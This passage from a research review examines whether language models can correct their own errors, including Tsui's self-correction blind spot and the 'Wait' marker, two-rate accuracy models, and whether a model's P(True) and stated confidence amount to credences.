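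|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

When GPT-3.5 failed to correct a wrong solution, it had usually detected the error. It rejected most of its wrong solutions but repaired only about a quarter of them in one attempt. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, which is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get a different answer without detecting that the old one was wrong.

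The detection rates warrant some caution because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would detect 100% of its errors. The detection prompt also referred to "this solution" and the correction prompt to "your previous solution", so the two tests differed in framing as well as task.

Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, based on each model's own guess. With a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%, perhaps because the guesses pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Li's main conclusion, that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct, depends largely on DeepSeek's 5 corrections out of 30.

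### Two rates

Self-correction can also spoil right answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the effect of each round with two rates:

new accuracy = CL × old accuracy + CS × (1 − old accuracy)

CL, the "confidence level", is the probability that a right answer is still right after the round. CS, the "critique score", is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Despite its name, CL does not measure how confident the model says it is.

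Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. After one round it has 66.5 + 3 = 69.5 right answers. It fixed 3 but spoiled 3.5. If the rates stay the same, accuracy approaches

CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS) = 0.10 ÷ 0.15 = 66.7%

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by CL − CS = 0.85, so accuracy after five rounds is 68.1%. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, although accuracy here falls toward it from above. If the model started at 50% accuracy with the same rates, it would improve to 52.5% in the first round.

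Accuracy is harder to improve through self-correction when the first answers are good. If a model changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, it must fix more than 11.7% of its wrong answers to improve on a starting accuracy of 70%, and more than 78% to improve on 94%.

The two rates don't show how many errors the model detected. A model could fix 10% of its wrong answers by detecting 10% of them and repairing all of those, or by detecting 80% and repairing one in eight of those.

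To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for the combinations of models and tests they tried. Constant rates are only an approximation, because the questions a model still gets wrong after several rounds are probably harder, but for Llama 3 8B the measured rates hardly changed. When they asked that model "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell toward the limit, as in the example above.

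### Early gains that depended on the answer key

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers in some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could never spoil a right one. In the two-rate model, this makes CL equal to 1, and accuracy climbs toward 100% as long as the language model fixes any errors.

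Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered, wrote feedback on its answer and used the feedback to answer again, for up to two rounds. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Test | First answer | With answer key | Without key, one round | Without key, two rounds |
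|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Knowing which answers are wrong helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random untried option, then doing the same for those still wrong, would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. This is close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by revising its own answers.

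Without the answer key, accuracy never rose above that of the first answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so far on CommonsenseQA that at most half of its right answers survived the first round. Abandoning right answers is the opposite of trusting one's own answers too much. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to look for problems can push it toward another plausible option. The wording of the request also mattered. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify its answer and explain.

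Some reported gains also came from giving the model more attempts. In one method, several copies of a model debate a question. Using nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### The same error in two turns

A model may leave an error standing because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own turn already contains the wrong answer and the model continues from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message and the model starts a new reply. Tsui then calculates

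blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own output has a blind spot of 75%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model with rates of 8% and 2% has the same blind spot.

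The errors came from three sets: 286 trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions in which language models had made genuine mistakes. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tests of logical deduction and object tracking gave a similar average, 62.8%.

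Missing knowledge can't explain these gaps, because the models corrected the same errors elsewhere. But models may correct fewer of their own errors without being more convinced that their own answers are true. When the wrong answer is in the model's own turn, the answer looks complete and there is no request to check it, so the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the role label from the effect of the position in the conversation. The rise in stated confidence in the previous section is more direct evidence of inflated judgment, because there the models had to give a judgment in both cases.

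### What "Wait" adds

Appending the word "Wait" to the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Because the word contains no information about the problem, this result suggests that the models already had the ability to find the right answer but didn't use it.

But "Wait" suggests that something is wrong. Tsui's three test sets contain only errors, so they can't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. In terms of the two-rate model, they measure something like CS but not CL.

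Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train chatbots, which seldom show anyone correcting their own mistake. In five common collections, the median response contains no correction marker such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of text by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning texts reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the texts were not about mathematics, but two of the three test sets were, so the model probably learned a habit of re-examining answers rather than new mathematics.

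Tsui also compared the internal activations of two small models in the two versions of the test. The average difference gives a direction associated with whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activations toward the user-turn state led the models to correct more of the errors in their own output, while shifting them in a random direction generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

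The 64.5% figure is for errors that the tested models mostly hadn't made. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The remaining errors may be beyond the models' knowledge. Even this small gain might come partly from a second look, because the comparison rate in the model's own turn is zero by construction. These results fit the feedback loop in Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, where few initially wrong answers ended up right.

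### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. As a model processes text, it passes through a series of internal states. For each step, a matrix describes how a small disturbance in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of this product is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of the product makes disturbances die out. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then persist and distort its later judgment. They also state a condition for a marker such as "Wait" to work:

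κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

where κ measures the size of the disturbance that the marker causes, relative to the internal state.

The theory doesn't describe the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats a model's own errors as disturbances of its internal state and a user's errors as tokens, but in Tsui's test both are tokens with the same wording. The proof also assumes that the model can detect and revise an error if the disturbance fades, but a wrong sentence stays in the text even when the disturbance has faded.

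The condition for markers has further problems. The calculation in the proof gives κ < (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), but the theorem states the opposite inequality. If ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work in exactly the models that have a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range and say that training must first lower ρ, but "Wait" works without training. They test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

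The reported data don't support the theory either. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, falling to 6.9% with "Wait". But 64.5% is also Tsui's average for 14 other models, and 6.9% is what remains after reducing it by 89.3%. Elsewhere, Petrova and Vejsiu give their four models' blind spots as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, an average of only 35.7%. Tsui's explanation, based on training data, has much better support, because changing the data changed the blind spot.

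### Errors in the middle of a solution

Models recover more often when the error occurs before they finish answering. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The table gives the share of problems solved without and with the inserted mistake. MATH-500 contains competition problems.

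| Model | GSM8K, no mistake | GSM8K, mistake inserted | MATH-500, no mistake | MATH-500, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
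| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The last two are reasoning models, but Llama and Qwen also recovered in over 40% of cases without reasoning training. An unfinished solution gives the model more chances to detect a mistake, because it has to keep writing and a later step may conflict with the question. The experiment didn't test errors placed in a user's message, so it can't show whether the models would have recovered more often from those. Silver and colleagues also warn that inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than a model's own.

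When another model had written the beginning of a GSM8K solution, QwQ recovered far less often, in 24.0% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 still recovered in 87.0%. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ tended not to start its usual self-checking when the text was in an unfamiliar style.

### Accepting a fix to one's own draft

A model could also resist correction after someone else has found the error and supplied the fix. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with four mid-tier models and the models' own drafts. The tasks came from IFEval, so a program could confirm that a draft broke an instruction, such as to use only capital letters, and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model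 from another family judged the same edit in a fresh context.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and fresh models that had not written them rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7) is not evidence that models defend their own text. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the writers cited a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original.

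The comparison depends on how strict the fresh models were. Rejection rates for the four writers ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%, and those for their fresh counterparts from 8.8% to 43.6%. A test with the same model in both roles would avoid this problem. The study also included no harmful edits, so a model that accepted every suggestion would look perfectly impartial. Because an edit suggests that the draft needs changing, the study measures willingness to accept a repair more than the ability to detect an error. Its results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that models accept too many of their own wrong answers when nobody points out a problem.

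### How reasoning models check themselves

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and in some cases a negative one. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 57% of the errors placed in its own output. Appending "Wait" after the error raised this to 90%, about the same as the 91% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3.

These models correct their own natural errors much less often. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the reasoning between one such answer and the next left the answer unchanged or equally correct, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

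The 2% figure understates how well the checking works, because many first answers were already right. If a model starts at 80% accuracy, a gain of 3 points means it fixed a net 15% of its wrong answers. The figure also leaves out mistakes the model corrected before reaching a first answer. Still, much of what looks like self-checking only confirms the first answer.

Training on examples of checking doesn't necessarily teach a model to correct itself. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions with more of this checking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because first answers improved. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning with artificial errors and their corrections. The models improved little even on simple tasks, because their own errors differed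 from the artificial ones. They often repeated an error even after detecting it. Tsui measured the benefit of training on inserted errors, so it may not carry over fully to real ones.

### Training models to judge their own work

Language models now correct themselves best in mathematics and science, when they have been trained with feedback on their judgments of their own attempts. Training a model only to solve problems is not a reliable substitute. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that models rewarded for answers that a program can check are often overconfident about their outputs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to solve problems didn't improve their judgments of their own answers to match their gains in problem solving.

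Training only on those judgments, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, improved both judging and solving. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems brought that accuracy to only 46.0%. The model trained on judgments was also slightly better at solving problems than the one trained to solve them (21.7% against 20.2%). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage in judging was small (69.5% against 68.8%).

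Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then based 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still receive 24% of the reward by identifying its flaws, but received nothing if it called the proof perfect.

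After this training, the model improved its proofs by repeatedly assessing and revising them. With a much larger search, using 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used the fact that a model can find errors more easily when it sees a correct solution. They trained Qwen3-8B to give the same feedback without the solution that it gave with it. Before this training, the model's ratings of its own answers rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. The table shows accuracy on science questions that the model had answered correctly in none of its attempts or in fewer than a fifth of them:

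| Method | Never solved before | Solved in under a fifth of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained self-checking | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained checking | 21.0% | 42.4% |

On mathematics problems, rewarding only correct verdicts on whether a solution was right helped little, which shows that detecting errors better isn't enough to correct them. In another test, the verdicts came from the answer key, so the model was always told correctly whether its solution was wrong. On the easier of two sets of hard problems, ordinary feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained feedback raised it by another 3.2 points.

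Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solving model to use the checker's feedback. Its first attempts improved too, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same set, even with no checker present. The same amount of further training without feedback did not improve them.

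## Whether a self-judgment can count as credence

An inflated self-judgment could still be a credence, because people's credences are often inflated too. Someone who is 90% sure of answers that turn out right 70% of the time is still that confident, and their confidence affects which bets they take and which answers they check. It is less clear that a language model's P(True) works this way, since the number can change when the same answer appears in a different turn of the conversation.

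### What a credence has to do

Accounts of credence usually include four requirements:

1. Coherence: credences follow the rules of probability, so a credence of 0.7 in a claim goes with 0.3 in its denial.
2. Sensitivity to evidence: they rise and fall with relevant information, ideally by the amount that Bayes' rule gives.
3. A role in action: together with what people want, their credences explain what they do.
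4. Stability: they stay the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the wording of a question.

Nobody meets these requirements perfectly, so the question is how closely a system has to meet them.

Philosophers also disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists think it is a real mental state that helps cause behavior, while behaviorists think it is a formal summary of someone's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it literally and in the mentalist sense. These researchers mostly cite confidence reports and sampled answers, not consistent choices, and they hope to learn about the model's internal processing. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's statements that it is confident, because training teaches models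 to imitate how people write.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for beliefs in a model's internal activations. Bets for money can reveal a person's credences, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On their account, an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on settled questions the model should know, coherent (including when a sentence is reworded), uniform across subjects, and used by the model to determine its output. The accuracy criterion covers only questions the model should know, so overrating answers to obscure questions wouldn't disqualify a representation.

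Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on any one criterion. In earlier work, they tested probes, which are small programs trained to read "true" or "false" from a model's activations. Accuracy was above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were apparently detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. P(True) could have the same problem if it partly measures how acceptable an answer sounds.

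Some skeptics hold that a system that only predicts the next token can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we came to track the truth partly as a means to that end. In a related paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), they treat the existence of such beliefs as an empirical question. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes arguments meant to debunk AI mentality. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) raises the separate question of whether norms of coherence apply to language models. If they don't, an incoherent model isn't irrational, but its numbers are still a poor guide to what it will do.

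### From a token probability to a credence

Even if a model has credences, it is unclear how to read them from its output. Keeling and Street consider several rules for converting token probabilities into a credence. In an invented example, a model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" assigns these probabilities to the next token: "Yes" 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.06 and irrelevant words 0.04.

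The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.60, as the credence. But "Sure" means the same thing, and adding its probability gives 0.70. The credences in the claim and its denial then add up to only 0.90. Dividing by that total gives 0.78 but leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 6% chance of writing "Probably" with a 70% chance of writing "Yes" or "Sure".

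The lettered options used for P(True) avoid most of this problem, because "(A)" has no synonyms. But Keeling and Street raise another objection, which applies to P(True) too. Models give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and any rule based on one prompt arbitrarily favors that wording.

Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, raises a similar problem. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. But in the latitude experiments described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was best calibrated at 3.3. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.80. If a credence can be overconfident, better calibration doesn't show that the model's real credence is 0.80 rather than 0.99.

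A stated percentage is a random draw from several figures the model might have given, so Keeling and Street don't consider a single report reliable. A credence in a claim also may not be the same thing as a belief about how probable the claim is. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version of the view that they are the same against a well-known counterexample. Suppose you know that your evidence is either strongly for a claim or strongly against it, but not which. You may be about 50% confident in the claim without thinking that its probability on the evidence is near 50%. If the counterexample succeeds, P(True) and a stated percentage could differ without either being a mistake.

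### One number behind many answers

One response to these objections treats each output as an imperfect measurement of the credence, not as the credence itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers to many different prompts. It used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average.

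Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three asking for the probability of the event and 13 asking for a decision. Most of the decision prompts came in sets of three that should get the same answer. For example, one prompt in a set might tell the model to act if the probability is above 33.3%, another might state that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third might offer a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who only wants the best average result should act in all three when the probability is above one-third.

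Smolin and Wilder then estimated the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions also remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that they had left out when fitting their statistical model. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

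This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a credence, at least about patients, games and experiments. But Smolin and Wilder didn't ask models about their own answers or move an answer between turns. They found that the strongest models respond consistently to different descriptions of a decision, which is different from judging an answer the same way regardless of who gave it.

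Other evidence on whether models act on their confidence is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to use it to reduce their losses, even when errors carry severe penalties. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, cites experiments in which shifting a model's activations along a direction linked to confidence changed how often it declined to answer. These findings are compatible, because confidence can influence a decision even if the model doesn't weigh the costs correctly.

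Models also respond to evidence, though not always by the right amount. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models had high confidence when given relevant evidence and low confidence when given irrelevant evidence. Bayes' rule predicts the first result. The second fits the rule only if confidence was already low, because irrelevant evidence should not change a credence.

The latitude experiments allow a more exact comparison. When the fictitious adviser disagreed with a first answer that Gemma couldn't see, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level. By Bayes' rule, that level should equal the accuracy that the prompt stated for the adviser:

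| Adviser's stated accuracy | Level below which switching is rational | Level below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually gave up answers in which it had 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. The confidence level at which it gave up answers rose with the adviser's accuracy, so both its initial confidence and the quality of the advice affected what it did. Its confidence behaved like a credence, but Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement.

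### When authorship is evidence

A judge's credence in an answer may depend on who wrote it if authorship is evidence about whether the answer is true. Authorship can be evidence because of the author's record, or because the answer may be the only remaining trace of work the judge can't see. Kumaran and colleagues mention theories of human self-evaluation in which people use their own choices as a stand-in for the evidence behind them.

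Suppose a judge gives an answer a credence of 0.5 and then learns that an earlier, independent look endorsed it. Such looks endorse 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If the earlier look had rejected the answer, the credence would fall to 0.25. Endorsements occur in 60% of cases and rejections in 40%, so the average credence stays at 0.5 (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25). Independent looks therefore move a rational judge's confidence up or down depending on the result, but don't raise it on average.

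Now suppose the earlier look used the same information as the judge and made the same mistakes. It would have endorsed this answer whether or not it was true, so the endorsement is no new evidence and the credence should stay at 0.5. If half of the earlier looks endorse the answer regardless and the other half are independent, so that overall they endorse 90% of true answers and 70% of false ones, the credence should rise only to 0.56.

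A reasoning model whose earlier calculation is no longer in the conversation can therefore be right to gain confidence from its own answer. But any judge given the same information should gain just as much confidence, for example if a user message explained that a long calculation had produced the answer and that such calculations support 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Any extra increase from having the answer in the model's own turn would need another explanation.

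In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the model had taken no earlier look at the forced options. The transcript may have deceived the model by giving it reason to believe it had chosen the option, but this can't justify the largest increases. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.02 in the user's turn and 0.60 in its own, the change is rational only if the model, on its earlier look, would endorse true answers about 73 times as often as false ones. With the 80% and 40% in the example, the probability would rise only from 0.02 to 0.04. The transcript also showed only a short answer such as "B", with no sign of hidden work.

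### Whether the author knows more than an outsider

A model might also be justified in placing extra trust in its own answers if it had information about them that no outsider has. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

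To reduce this advantage, they hid the answers, so the judges had to predict from the question alone whether a given model would get it right. If a model had privileged access to the limits of its own knowledge, it should have predicted its own correctness better than another model could. But Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a judge that always predicted a right answer would score about as well. Accuracy can also miss differences in how well judges separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a small model trained to predict Gemma 3 27B's correctness had an accuracy of 79.6%, when always predicting that Gemma was right would have scored 78.8%. Yet its AUROC was 0.811, so it was fairly good at ranking Gemma's right answers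 above its wrong ones. Llama and Qwen could differ in this ability and still have nearly the same accuracy.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, avoid this problem in related tests by using a skill score that subtracts what a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, would achieve. By that standard, both judges, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, would show almost no skill.

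Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of graded answers from eight models, each labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. This "generalized correctness model" separated Llama3-70B's right answers from its wrong ones much better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. The comparison favors Qwen, since Llama had no such training, but it shows that a small model trained on graded answers can judge a much larger model's answers better than the larger model can without that training.

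The evidence for introspection mostly concerns a model's behavior, not whether its answers are true. Binder and colleagues (2024), whose work Zeng and colleagues cite, trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behavior. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that the record didn't contain. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

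Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B show a similar contrast. After the model had answered a question, Kumaran used its activations to predict whether it would later show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The predictions had an AUROC of about 0.94, roughly 0.12 higher than predictions from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. The same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66, no better than those two signals. The activations therefore added information beyond those signals about what the model would do, but little about whether its answer was right.

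Models can also be wrong about their own behavior. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a misleading sentence added to a math problem wouldn't change their answer. With the sentence added, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Training improved these predictions in three families of open models, but tests across models suggested that the improvement came from better knowledge of how models behave, not from privileged access.

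Even if introspection let a model predict its own behavior better than an outside observer could, this would do little to justify inflated self-judgments. A model may correctly predict that it would give the same answer again, but that is evidence for the answer only if the answers it repeats are right more often than the ones it doesn't.

### Four readings of an inflated self-judgment

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.60 in the user's turn and 0.80 in its own turn. It also has the chance to bet on the answer, winning one point if it is right and losing three if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the probability is above 0.75. There are four ways to understand such a model, and they differ in what they predict when the answer moves to the model's own turn:

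| Reading | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| One overconfident credence | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A credence plus a reporting bias | Rises | Model still declines |
| Several credences that depend on context | Rises | Model now accepts |
| No credence, only a response to the prompt | May change | No regular relation to the stated probability |

On the first reading, the model has a real credence that is too high, perhaps because it learned something false or because it selected an answer it overrates. This explains why a model may accept its own errors even when it judges them in a fresh context. Several experiments have found that the judgment changes when only the turn containing the answer changes, which is evidence against this reading as a complete account. The reading could still explain the inflation that remains when the answer is in the user's turn.

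If the model instead has a stable credence but reports it with a bias, its actions should reflect the lower figure. This reading would be less plausible if moving the answer changed the model's decisions as much as its reports, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the latitude experiments, Gemma changed its first answer much less often when it could see that answer, so the effect was not limited to its reports.

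Kumaran's experiments seem to support a reporting bias, but they are open to another interpretation. Models answered questions, stated their confidence and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The answer's token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. In models without special reasoning training, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49).

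Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its correctness. But a false belief guides action just as a true one does, so if a model gives weight to misleading evidence, its credence will predict its decisions but not the truth. Raising the penalty for errors before asking for a confidence rating could help show whether the rating reflects readiness to commit or credence, because a higher penalty should reduce readiness to commit without changing credence.

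The several-credences reading holds that a model has a separate degree of belief in each conversation, which guides what it does there. If a model judges mutually exclusive options in separate conversations, its confidence in them can add up to more than 100% without refuting this reading. Evidence that a model's stated probability predicts its decisions in the same conversation no better than its decisions in another would count against the reading.

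Smolin and Wilder ran a comparable test. They had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning usually still had some predictive value. So a model's credence can depend on its context. New reasoning can be a good reason for a model to change its credence, but a new turn label is not. Credences that depended on the label would be real but would fail the requirement of stability.

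According to the last reading, there is no credence behind the answers. It would count against this reading if a few of a model's judgments reliably predicted its decisions in new kinds of task. Smolin and Wilder found this in the most capable models, so the reading now fits weaker models better. It might still be true of self-judgments, which they didn't test. They also acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. Mentalists would still need to know whether an internal state with the right role produces the pattern, while behaviorists would count the pattern itself as most of what a credence requires.

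### The limits of recalibration

Whichever reading is right, a developer can correct a model's average overconfidence by adjusting its scores afterwards. If answers that get a P(True) of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, a program can replace each 0.9 with 0.7. Recalibration usually applies an increasing function, which preserves the order of the scores.

For the same reason, recalibration can't help a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a right answer and a wrong one both have a P(True) of 0.9, recalibration might lower both to 0.7. If the wrong one had the higher score, it keeps the higher score. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their generalized correctness model using 5% of the data. For Gemma 3 27B's answers, the expected calibration error fell from 0.029 to 0.016, while the AUROC stayed at 0.865. Improving the AUROC requires additional information. Training on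 the records of several models, rather than Gemma's alone, had already raised it from 0.811 to 0.865.

Recalibration also can't make a model's judgments agree across turns. A single increasing function will map 0.60 and 0.80 to different numbers. A developer could use a separate increasing function for each turn, but that would only make the averages equal. Suppose a right answer gets 0.70 in the user's turn and 0.80 in the model's own, while a wrong answer gets 0.40 and 0.90. The functions could equalize the averages of 0.55 and 0.85, but the right answer would still rank first in the user's turn and second in the model's own. The judgments could agree only if the functions gave both answers the same score, which would remove all information about which one is better.

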